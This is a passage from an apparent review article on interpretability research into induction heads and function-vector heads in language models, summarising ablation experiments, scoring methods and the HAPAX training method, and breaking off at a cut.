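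In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' output while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. Inserting that output into a prompt that asked for a translation from Japanese to Chinese could make the model produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads apparently carried the word's meaning without specifying the language.

English copying survived the removal of either type of head, probably because the other type can also do it. This is a realistic example of how redundancy makes single removals misleading.

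The findings weaken the 2022 argument without contradicting its examples. Some heads copy both tokens and meanings. For example, the third-strongest token head in Llama-2-7B also attends to the ends of words. In one of the two models whose training Feucht and colleagues followed, some concept heads had earlier been good at copying tokens. But if most heads that copy meanings are poor at copying random tokens, a few that do both are weak evidence that the heads found by the 2022 test perform most of the abstract work. Feucht and colleagues tested particular tasks and did not measure the token-loss difference, so their results don't show how much either type of head contributes to it.

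### Counting partial matches

The circuit in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, which blends longer and shorter matches, compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. In the simplest version, an earlier position with n matching tokens gets a weight of e^(βn), and

probability of a token = total weight of the positions where it occurs / total weight of all the positions considered

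β controls how strict the matching is. Suppose k is 2, and the last two tokens have occurred together once before, followed by X. At ten other positions, only one of the two tokens matches, and the next token is Y. If β is 5, the full match has a weight of about 22,000 and the ten partial matches have a combined weight of about 1,500, so X gets a probability of 94 percent. If β is 2, the weights are about 55 and 74, and X gets 42 percent. If β is 0, every position counts equally, and the circuit predicts the tokens that have been most common in the text.

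Softer matching is useful when exact matches are too rare to be reliable. The study also shows that attention to a special token at the start of the text can act like a small fixed count added for every possible next token, which prevents overconfident predictions after one or two matches. Trained two-layer transformers, including a standard one with an MLP, developed attention patterns like those in the theory. But the sequences were artificial, with a vocabulary of five tokens and rules that depended on the last two tokens, so the results don't establish that the formula describes heads in large language models.

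Saanum (2025) found related evidence in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the current token has occurred several times, with a different token after it each time, some induction heads prefer the most recent of these following tokens and others prefer the first. Some also take into account what came before the current token, as in the longer matches seen in the small models.

### The cost of a wider definition

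Although each of these findings can be described as a discovery about induction heads, together they make it unclear what the majority claim means. Olsson and colleagues stated it in terms of fuzzy matching, where a head finds an earlier item similar to the current token and promotes something similar to what came after that item. They required only similarity "in some space" and didn't specify which kinds count.

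Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model's token-loss difference is 0.40 nats and is the sum of separate contributions. Exact repetition contributes 0.10, fuzzy matches such as translations and rhymes 0.12, partial matches and word frequencies 0.10, and other processes 0.08.

| What counts as induction | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 0.10 nats | 25% |
| Exact repetition and fuzzy matches | 0.22 nats | 55% |
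| Both of these, plus partial matches and word frequencies | 0.32 nats | 80% |

If the definition of induction is broadened from exact repetition to include similarity, induction's share of in-context learning rises from a minority to a large majority, although the model has not changed. The broader claim is also less informative. If we knew that exact repetition accounts for most in-context learning, we could predict which tokens will benefit from context and what removing the responsible heads will do. We can predict much less from knowing only that some kind of similarity is involved.

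The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning becomes almost impossible to refute if induction is defined broadly enough. All use of earlier text passes through attention heads, so if any comparison of queries with keys counts as matching and any transfer of information counts as copying, nearly all in-context learning involves induction by definition.

A broader definition can still be reasonable, because the poetry head copies in the same way as a literal induction head. But the definition has to specify in advance which matches count, so that an experiment could show that most in-context learning depends on something else. It also needs a test that finds the heads it covers. The prefix-matching score can miss heads that match only by meaning, so removing the highest-scoring heads doesn't directly test the fuzzy version of the claim that Olsson and colleagues made about large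 models.

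## Removing heads from larger models when head types overlap

Researchers identified induction heads in larger models by their prefix-matching scores and found that removing them sharply reduced few-shot accuracy. But a head with a high score may also do something else that few-shot tasks require. Yin and Steinhardt argued that this overlap had misled earlier researchers. When they kept the heads that also carry a summary of the task, removing the other induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

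### Early ablations in models with 8 to 66 billion parameters

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They used 14 standard language tests, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Testing every head separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

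importance = average of | head's output · gradient of the loss with respect to that output |

A head's importance score approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output were zero. The team then set heads to zero, 10 percent at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70 percent of the heads were gone.

They added up the prefix-matching scores of all the heads and tracked how much of this total remained as they removed unimportant heads, rather than removing the induction heads as a group. Much of the total remained after they had removed the first 20 percent of heads, and it began to fall steeply only after 40 percent. They concluded that induction heads overlap with the important heads, which they took as support for the 2022 proposal.

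The overlap is weak evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning. As the share of heads removed rose from 40 to 70 percent, the model quickly lost prefix-matching capacity but its average accuracy barely changed, although the two curves used slightly different removal orders. Importance was also not specific to learning from examples. The rank correlation between heads' importance with one example and with five was 0.41, but it was nearly as high (0.39) between no examples and one. The importance formula also takes an absolute value, so a head that harms the answer can count as important.

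Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested induction heads by removing the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from two models. That meant about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average output on ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

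Their main tasks had no familiar answer that a model could recall from training. In the repetition task, for example, sequences such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo", and random letters have the label "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, the label depends on categories, so a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". Accuracy in percent, with ten examples for two labels and 20 for four, was:

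| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
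| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing 1 percent of the heads lowered accuracy most on the repetition task in Llama-3-8B, by 31.6 percentage points. Removing 3 percent brought that model's accuracy close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Removing random heads did much less damage throughout.

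Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary classification tasks, where they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, removing 1 percent of Llama-3-8B's heads cut this benefit by 63.8 percent when they were induction heads and by 11.8 percent when they were chosen at random. On a sentiment test, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113 percent, so the model did worse with examples than without. Hate speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

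They then left the heads in place and blocked only part of their attention. In these heads, a token could no longer attend to tokens that came right after earlier tokens of the same category. On most tasks, this hurt Llama-3-8B nearly as much as removing the heads. For example, its accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3 percent with 1 percent of the heads blocked. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more damage than removal, perhaps because it forced the heads to attend to the wrong tokens.

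This rules out some alternatives, since the damage came from losing a particular pattern of attention. But when the model is about to give a label, the blocked positions include all the labels in the earlier examples. Blocking them would impair any head that reads those labels, whether it copies one or uses them to work out the task. Crosbie and Shutova noted that disabling one part of a model can't show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

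### How to find function-vector heads

There was already evidence of heads that read the labels to work out the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed that a model's attention heads can carry a compact summary of the task in the prompt, which they called a function vector. They found the heads responsible as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Average each head's output at the last token of the prompt.
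2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold". The prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

For a head a, a task t and a shuffled prompt p̃, the function-vector score is

score(a) = P(correct answer | p̃, with a's output replaced by ā(t)) − P(correct answer | p̃)

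where ā(t) is the head's average output on the correct prompts. If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives the head's overall score. The function vector for a task is the sum of ā(t) over the highest-scoring heads.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues built function vectors from ten heads. They tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples. Adding one of these vectors partway through the model raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1 to 90.8 percent when the examples had shuffled answers, and from 5.5 to 57.5 percent when there were no examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "The word 'x' means", it raised the share of completions containing the opposite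 from 1.5 to 55.2 percent.

These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would in the same prompt, but not all of them follow the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens. Their outputs also differ from a copied token, because the average of those outputs over many prompts with different answers still triggers the task on new words.

### Two groups of heads with correlated scores

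Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores for every head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. They treated the top 2 percent of heads by each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, to avoid choosing and testing heads on the same tasks.

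The induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlapped. Seven of the models had no heads in both groups, and the other five had an overlap of 5 to 15 percent. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20, so they share at most three. The smallest model has only 48 heads, or about one of each type, so its lack of overlap is weak evidence that the types are distinct. The function-vector heads were also in slightly deeper layers on average.

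Induction scores and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. This correlation matters more as an experimenter removes more heads. Removing the top 20 percent by induction score, for example, also removes many of the function-vector heads.

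However, a head can rank high without doing much induction. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B had prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more, so a head at the 95th percentile would score below 0.3, far short of the top score of 0.98. If the distribution is similar in other models, many function-vector heads attend where induction predicts more often than most heads do, but still only a small part of the time.

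When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads without allowing for the overlap, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as in the earlier work. But removing function-vector heads reduced it even more, and the gap between the effects of removing induction and function-vector heads was wider in larger models. The two effects converged as the researchers removed more heads, as one would expect if the two removals increasingly targeted the same heads.

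### Exclusion ablation

To separate the two types, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top heads by induction score but spared any that were also in the top 2 percent by function-vector score. They then did the reverse. They replaced the spared heads with the next ones in the ranking, so the number of removed heads stayed the same.

Consider a made-up model with 100 heads, in which the top 2 percent is two heads. An experimenter wants to remove five induction heads:

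| Head | Rank by induction score | Rank by function-vector score | In the ordinary removal? | In the removal with exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| D | 4 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 6 | 52 | No | Yes |

Suppose the intact model gets 80 percent of few-shot questions right. Accuracy falls to 60 percent after the ordinary removal, 76 percent after the removal with exclusion, and 77 percent after removing five random heads. So nearly all the damage from the ordinary removal depends on including head C. An experimenter who looked only at the induction ranking would attribute the whole 20-point drop to induction.

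In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still reduced it a lot, and the gap between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two removals had similar effects.

The comparison in both directions is the best part of this evidence. If few-shot learning depended only on heads that are strongly of both types, sparing those heads should have made both removals nearly harmless. One removal still did damage, so some heads outside the top induction group must be important. The result also held when the team replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output instead of averages.

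However, the team's method of choosing heads favors function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Heads with a proven effect on some few-shot tasks would be expected to affect others. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the tasks are similar. A fairer comparison would choose induction heads by their causal effect on copying.

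Function-vector heads' scores also don't explain why these heads became more important relative to induction heads in larger models. The scores did not rise steadily with size, and Llama 2 had some of the lowest. Adding the function vector restored most of the accuracy lost through shuffling in most of the other models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

The results also do not fully account for the earlier damage in Llama-3-8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that studies such as Crosbie and Shutova's credited induction heads with the effects of function-vector heads. This is plausible, but they did not test Llama-3-8B or the letter-sequence tasks with exclusion. The tasks also differed. Every answer in Crosbie and Shutova's "Foo" and "Bar" tasks was a label the model could copy from the prompt, whereas Yin and Steinhardt classified 32 of the 45 tasks they used for scoring and testing as abstractive, meaning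 the model has to generate the answer. Induction heads may therefore matter more on tasks where copying helps.

### Can exclusion hide real induction?

In the made-up example, sparing head C protected accuracy, but C was also the third-strongest induction head. The experiment shows that C matters, but not which of its functions matters. If the model needs C to find and copy something, sparing it removed a real effect of induction from the results along with the confound.

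Exclusion can also spare too few heads. Head E ranks third by function-vector score but just misses the cutoff for exclusion, so it is still removed and some of the confound may remain. The actual removals did little damage in models above a billion parameters, so the conclusion for those models is threatened by the first problem but not by this one.

The spared heads have fairly high induction scores, so they may take over some copying when the purer induction heads are removed, which would hide the purer heads' contribution. Removing both groups together, with enough random controls, would help to show whether either group can compensate for the loss of the other.

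A deeper worry is that function-vector heads might themselves perform induction on abstract patterns. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines this possibility in Gemma 2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. It builds on a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues about symbolic induction heads, which continue a pattern of roles instead of particular tokens. In the pattern ABA, for example, the third item must repeat the first, whatever the items are. Yang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.82 between these heads and function-vector heads, and conjectured that function vectors carry out symbolic induction.

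If so, a function vector should replace the output of the symbolic induction heads. In the 2026 experiment, adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 percent on ABA and from 11 to 89 percent on ABB. Random vectors of the same length did not help. With the function vector still added, removing seven symbolic induction heads left accuracy at 89 percent on ABB but lowered it to 65 percent on ABA. The vector could therefore replace the output of those heads fully on ABB and partly on ABA.

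Removing nine retrieval heads, which turn the predicted role into an actual token, reduced accuracy to 29 percent on ABB and 13 percent on ABA. The function vector evidently supplies the rule, which other heads have to apply.

This result comes from two rules in one model, and both rules involve repetition, which abstract induction is naturally suited to handle. Naming a country's capital doesn't obviously involve matching and copying in the same way. Still, the result means that sparing function-vector heads may also spare heads that perform abstract induction.

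The exclusion result counts against the 2022 proposal mainly if induction means literal matching. It is strong evidence that heads specializing in literal matching contribute little to few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters, at least on tasks like these. It is much weaker evidence against fuzzy induction, because heads that match by meaning or role may have high function-vector scores, and exclusion could then leave in place the heads that a test of fuzzy induction should remove.

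### Why token loss gives a different answer

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the removals, excluding heads that counted as both types, and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type of head had little more effect than removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but the gap between the two effects shrank as the models got larger.

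The two measures therefore rank the heads in opposite orders. This explains much of the conflict with the 2022 paper, which relied on token loss.

More detailed measurements suggest the token-loss difference has another weakness here. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and repeated both removals with exclusion. They confirmed that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. They also measured the damage at each position in the text after removing 9 percent of the heads.

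Removing function-vector heads raised the loss from early in the text, and the damage then largely levelled off. Removing induction heads did less damage near the start and more as the text went on. In the ordinary model, however, removing function-vector heads still did more damage at late positions. The token-loss difference hides this, as a made-up example with increases in nats shows:

| Heads removed | Increase in loss at 50th token | Increase in loss at 500th token | Fall in token-loss difference |
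|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Function-vector heads | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

By the token-loss difference, induction heads look four times as important. At the 500th token, losing function-vector heads costs more than twice as much.

The right description depends on what the function-vector heads do early in the text. They may help the model use the first 50 tokens, which would be in-context learning that the token-loss difference leaves out. Or they may help with prediction in general, in which case the subtraction correctly removes their effect. The position curves are consistent with both possibilities, so neither the token-loss difference nor the loss at late positions is enough alone to measure the induction heads' share of in-context learning.

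The measures also diverged as the 3-billion-parameter model trained, with no heads removed. Its few-shot performance improved while its token-loss difference declined, because predictions of early tokens improved more than those of later ones. In the 2022 models, the token-loss difference had stayed flat. A researcher using this difference as a stand-in for few-shot learning would have concluded that the newer model was getting worse at learning from its prompt.

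### Heads that change from one type to the other

Function-vector heads may also need induction heads in order to form, in which case removing heads from a trained model would understate the role of induction. Yin and Steinhardt looked for such a connection in eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 steps, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened until the end of training.

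Many heads that ended training with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, sometimes as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose. The team found no heads that changed from high function-vector scores to high induction scores.

Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads became strong. Induction heads may therefore support few-shot learning early in training, and function-vector heads may take over later. But this evidence again comes from timing, and eight checkpoints give only a rough sequence.

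One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model would learn the simpler induction mechanism first and build the more effective function-vector mechanism from it, after which those heads would largely stop using induction. This fits the one-way change and the small effect of removing pure induction heads, but it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

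The other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention serves several purposes, even though they still perform induction. The team thought the exclusion results counted against this idea, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores did more damage than it should have if the combination were essential.

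The removal spared only the top 2 percent of heads by induction score, which weakens that objection. The function-vector heads it removed could still have ranked above most other heads on induction, even if their absolute scores were modest. The experiment shows that function-vector heads matter even without strong literal induction, but it doesn't show that they would matter if they did no induction at all.

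A falling prefix-matching score could also mean that a head has moved from matching tokens to matching meanings or roles. It would then do worse on random tokens, which have neither, but become more useful for few-shot tasks. This could fit both conjectures. It is plausible because Feucht and colleagues saw some heads go from copying tokens to copying meanings.

None of this shows that function-vector heads need an induction stage. Both types may develop in the same heads simply because those heads were already attending to useful positions. Testing for a causal link requires interfering with induction during training.

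### Models that depend more on induction heads

The balance between the two head types also depends on how a model gets its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared their ordinary 36-layer model with two alternatives, training all three on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The depth-grown model started with four layers, and they repeatedly duplicated its four middle layers until it had 36. The copies then trained independently. The looped model had 28 different layers and ran eight of them twice, for 36 steps in total.

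The grown and looped models gained more from context than the ordinary model and depended more on induction heads. When the team removed larger shares of the induction heads, again sparing the top function-vector heads, few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell further in these two models than in the ordinary one. For tokens late in the text, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads in both the grown and looped models. Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models.

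In the grown model, duplication spread the induction heads through the network. The 12 strongest at the end of training descended from only four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

This may partly explain the greater damage, because removing the top heads could remove a whole group of similar copies at once and leave fewer substitutes. Higher prefix-matching scores alone are not enough to explain it, since the looped model's top scores ended up close to the ordinary model's. The grown model also finished with higher few-shot performance than the ordinary one, even though its top heads had lower function-vector scores.

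Models with similar depth and identical training data differed in how much they relied on induction heads. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because the team trained only one model of each kind at each size. Even so, the results make it unlikely that induction heads account for the same share of in-context learning in all models of a given size.

### Are function-vector heads one mechanism?

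The method selects function-vector heads by their effect on the answer, and heads can have that effect for different reasons. If these heads work through several mechanisms, showing that they matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy would explain less about how models learn in context.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found heads with opposing effects in three Pythia models. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers with labels that followed a hidden rule, such as A when the sum is above 7 and B otherwise, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Some task-sensitive heads, which Wang called writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, supported the wrong one.

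Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. Removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In one case, removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29 nats, and removing both left it unchanged. An experimenter who removed all these heads together might have concluded that they have no effect.

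The heads' roles also changed between tasks. A group of heads that opposed the correct label under one type of rule helped the same model name opposites. On that second task, removing the group lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56. A head's average function-vector score over many tasks can hide such reversals.

These findings may not apply directly to the heads in the exclusion experiments, for two reasons. Wang selected heads by how much their direct contribution to the answer changed when the labels were shuffled, and did not check how many of them the standard method would find. The standard score is higher for heads that raise the probability of the correct answer, so the top 2 percent probably contains few cancellers. The intact models were also poor at these tasks, with accuracies of only 55 to 61 percent when there were two possible answers.

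Wang's results are more relevant to rankings that ignore the direction of a head's effect, as the gradient measure in OPT-66B did. For one type of rule, ranking heads by effect size alone recovered 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers. For the other type, it recovered 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers. The heads ranked as important could therefore be mostly helpful or mostly harmful, depending on the task.

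Different tasks can also use different function-vector heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares tasks that draw on stored knowledge with tasks that require understanding the prompt. It covers state-space models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, and hybrids that combine this memory with attention. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads for the two kinds of task did not necessarily overlap. The top heads were more consistent across the knowledge tasks than across the prompt-understanding tasks. A single ranking averaged over all tasks may therefore favour heads for the most common kind of task.

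There is more unity in how these heads combine examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the function vector for an individual prompt instead of averaging over many. They then restricted the attention at the last token to one example at a time, plus the question, and recorded the vector that each example produced by itself. The full vector was close to a weighted sum:

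function vector ≈ w(1) × v(1) + w(2) × v(2) + … + w(n) × v(n)

Here v(i) is the vector from example i, and w(i) is a weight that depends on the example's position and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2-2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was at least 0.925 (1 means they point in the same direction). Adding the sum to prompts without examples also recovered most of the true vector's effect on accuracy.

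The heads weight some examples more than others. If the task is to put verbs into the past tense, "put → put" is ambiguous because it also fits copying the word. On such a task with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32 percent of the heads' attention to examples when information could not pass between examples, and 61 percent when it could. The earlier context evidently helped the model identify the informative examples.

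In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the question mainly changed how much attention the function-vector heads paid to the examples overall, while replacing the examples had more effect on which kind of example they preferred. Tasks about capital letters were the main exception. The usual pattern differs from literal induction, in which the current token determines where the head attends. These results support treating function-vector heads as a distinct mechanism for gathering evidence about the task, at least for simple word-mapping tasks, but they don't show how later layers use the function vector.

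The function vector also encodes more than the task, including the format of the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal.

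In one case, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". A function vector for opposites built from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector built from French examples made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and one built from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

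Todd and colleagues had found function vectors more robust to changes in format. Across 20 prompt templates, the vectors raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2 to 40.0 percent. But the templates differed only in the labels and separators around open-ended questions, a much smaller change than switching to multiple choice.

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. At most four of the top 20 were also among the top 20 function-vector heads. Vectors from these heads had more consistent effects across formats than function vectors did, but usually weaker effects when the format stayed the same. When the team transferred head outputs from one format to another and looked for effects on the answer, they still found the usual function-vector heads. So the same heads can drive few-shot answers in different formats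 while carrying quite different information in each.

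## Training a model without reward for copying

Many of the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt tracked had high induction scores earlier in training, so function-vector heads could need induction heads in order to form, even if they matter most for few-shot accuracy in a finished model. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) tested this by training a model without rewarding it for copying repeated text. The model copied much worse than a normally trained one and never went through the usual phase change, but it learned abstractive tasks about as well. The method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

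### The masking rule

Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss over every token. HAPAX leaves a token out of this average if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the training sequence:

training loss = average of −ln(p) over the tokens that count

The model still reads the masked tokens and can use them to predict later ones.

Take the sentence "the old cat saw the dog and the old cat ran", with each word as one token. The second "old" and the second "cat" don't count toward the loss, because "the old" and "old cat" have occurred before. The third "the" and "ran" do count, because "and the" and "cat ran" are new, so an induction head could not have predicted either word.

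"Dog" also counts, and an induction head would get it wrong by favoring "old" after the second "the". The rule removes the positions where copying gives the right answer but keeps those where it gives a wrong one, so the right answer at the remaining positions is never a token that has already followed the current one. HAPAX therefore penalizes copying as well as withholding the reward for it. The best strategy is to find whatever followed the current token before and make it less likely.

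The rule also masks many tokens that a model could predict without copying. If "of the" occurs twice, the second "the" is masked, although any language model assigns a high probability to "the" after "of". The share of masked tokens therefore doesn't measure the share that depends on induction.

### The models

The main comparison is between two models with 1 billion parameters, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the architecture and settings of the Pythia model of that size, started from the same weights and trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text. HAPAX masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7 percent. Training stopped after 19,900 steps, about 14 percent of the usual length for a Pythia model.

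Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter variant, because a model can still learn to copy from near-repeats. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but the normal model represents them very similarly (cosine similarity 0.84). The stricter rule treats two tokens as the same if their similarity exceeds 0.3, and it masks 52.5 percent of the text.

In a control run of 5,000 steps, the team masked random positions instead, so that the model lost training signal but not specifically the reward for copying. The run was long enough for induction heads to form but too short to show much about abstractive tasks. The team also repeated the main comparison with 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion tokens.

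### How much copying remained

In the basic copying test, each model read 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. In relative terms, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the normal model's, and the stricter variant's was 89 percent lower. When the repeated passage came from Wikipedia, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose early in training and then declined. The early rise did not come from copying, since accuracy was the same when the model saw the passage only once. The later decline would be expected from a loss that penalizes repeats.

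The HAPAX model also did worse on 23 of the 24 extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt, that showed a statistically significant difference. When asked for the first of three words, the normal model was right 95 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 19 percent, which is worse than random choice among the three. The HAPAX model may have identified the right word but avoided repeating it, so these results do not show whether it failed to learn the tasks or only failed to give the answers.

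A shortage of training signal alone probably does not explain the loss of copying. Such a shortage should also have harmed abstractive tasks, but performance on those barely fell on average.

Each model has 128 attention heads. In the normal model, 12 of them scored above 80 percent on prefix matching at some point in training, and many of these rose suddenly and then declined. In the HAPAX model only one did, and the scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. The models differed less in the average score of their ten highest-scoring heads, which at the end of training was 61 percent in the normal model, 40 percent in the HAPAX model and 36 percent in the stricter variant.

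Many of the remaining heads no longer copied. The team replaced each head's output with its average and found that six of the top ten heads in the HAPAX model had been lowering the probability of the token due to be repeated, compared with two in the normal model. These heads still find the earlier match, as induction heads do, but they suppress the token that followed it instead of copying it, which is the behavior the masking rule rewards.

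Şahin and colleagues suggest another reason why matching survived. Models need previous-token heads for other tasks, such as assembling words from their pieces, and later heads may pick up the output of these heads even when copying isn't rewarded. To test this, the team inserted the output of a layer with a previous-token head, taken from the normal model at step 5,000, into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads whose scores rose were among those that ended up with high scores after normal training. The starting weights evidently favor certain heads. But a rise of 0.046 is small compared with the score of the HAPAX model's strongest head, which attends almost entirely where induction predicts. The penalty on repeats probably explains that head better, since a model has to find a repeat before it can avoid it.

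### Abstractive tasks

The team gave the models five examples per prompt on 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the past tense and translating a word into English. Average accuracy was 19.5 percent for the HAPAX model and 20.6 percent for the normal one. In the 2026 revision's count, 22 tasks showed a significant difference, and the HAPAX model was better on 13 of them.

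The normal model's average on abstractive tasks includes a good deal of copying, because a task can be classed as abstractive even when some of its prompts contain the answer. If a task has only four possible answers, the right one will usually appear among five examples. If the four are equally common, a model that repeats the answer from a random example will be right about a quarter of the time without understanding the task.

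The team therefore ran a target-excluded test, in which none of the examples has the same answer as the question. The normal model's average fell to 15.1 percent, while the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1 percent. Of the 28 tasks that now showed a significant difference, the HAPAX model was better on 26. Some of the individual results for the models with 1 billion parameters, in percent, show where the change came from:

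| Task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 64.1 | 15.8 | 2.8 | 35.4 |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Instrument a musician plays | 23.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Capital of a country | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Past tense of a verb | 54.6 | 78.8 | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Plural of a noun | 62.0 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
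| Word in capitals | 79.1 | 62.2 | 79.1 | 62.2 |

On the ordinary test, the HAPAX model fell furthest behind the normal model on classifying whole passages and on other tasks with few possible answers. The normal model did far worse on these same tasks when the answer was missing from the examples. It had apparently been picking its answers almost entirely from the labels in the prompt.

The target-excluded test is also biased. Sentiment has two labels, so when the right answer is "negative", all five examples are labeled "positive". A model that continues the pattern is always wrong, while one that has learned to avoid repeats can be right every time without using the review. The larger HAPAX model scored 86.7 percent on sentiment in this test but only 28.8 percent in the ordinary one, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If it had been judging the reviews, it would not have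 done so much worse when some of the examples had the right label.

So the ordinary test favors the normal model on tasks with few labels, and the target-excluded test favors HAPAX. The fairest comparison uses tasks where excluding the answer makes little difference, because each question has its own answer. The results for the models with 2.8 billion parameters, again in percent, separate these fairly well:

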